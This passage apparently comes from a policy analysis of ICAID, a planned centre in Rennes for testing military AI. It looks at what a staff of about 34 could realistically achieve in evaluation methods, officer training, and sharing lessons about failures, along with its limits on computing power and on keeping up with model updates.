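ICAID plans to have at least 34 staff. As an illustration, if ten of them handled management, security, finance and IT, 24 would remain for methods, training and lessons from operations. An even split would leave eight people for each.

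Eight good specialists could probably write a useful method for one type of system, such as image recognition, within about a year, especially if they started from civilian and national standards. They could not do the same for language models, autonomous drones and logistics software all at once. The members would have to choose, and image recognition would be a natural start because evaluators can check the answers. The right answer is much harder to define when a language model summarises an intelligence report.

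A small staff could provide training, since existing centres of similar size teach several hundred people a year. The training might be most useful to officers who will never build an AI system but have to decide whether to trust one. They would need to learn to ask what a figure like 95% refers to and under what conditions it was measured.

Collecting lessons depends more on goodwill, because the centre cannot oblige anyone to contribute. Armed forces do not like to report failures, least of all to other countries, and companies may use their contracts to keep faults confidential. The centre could encourage contributions by removing the names of units and suppliers from reports, and by offering members something in return, such as early warning of failures in a partner's system that might also occur in theirs.

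The centre will not be able to supply computing power itself, which large models need even for testing, so members will have to run demanding tests on their own machines or pay for other machines. It also cannot train an advanced model or choose what a defence ministry buys. If a country learned from the centre that its main system performed badly in winter, it would still have to find the money and a supplier to replace it.

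Suppliers can update a model several times a year, so within months test results may no longer apply to the version that units use. The staff in Rennes could work out which updates require a full new test and which need only a quick check.
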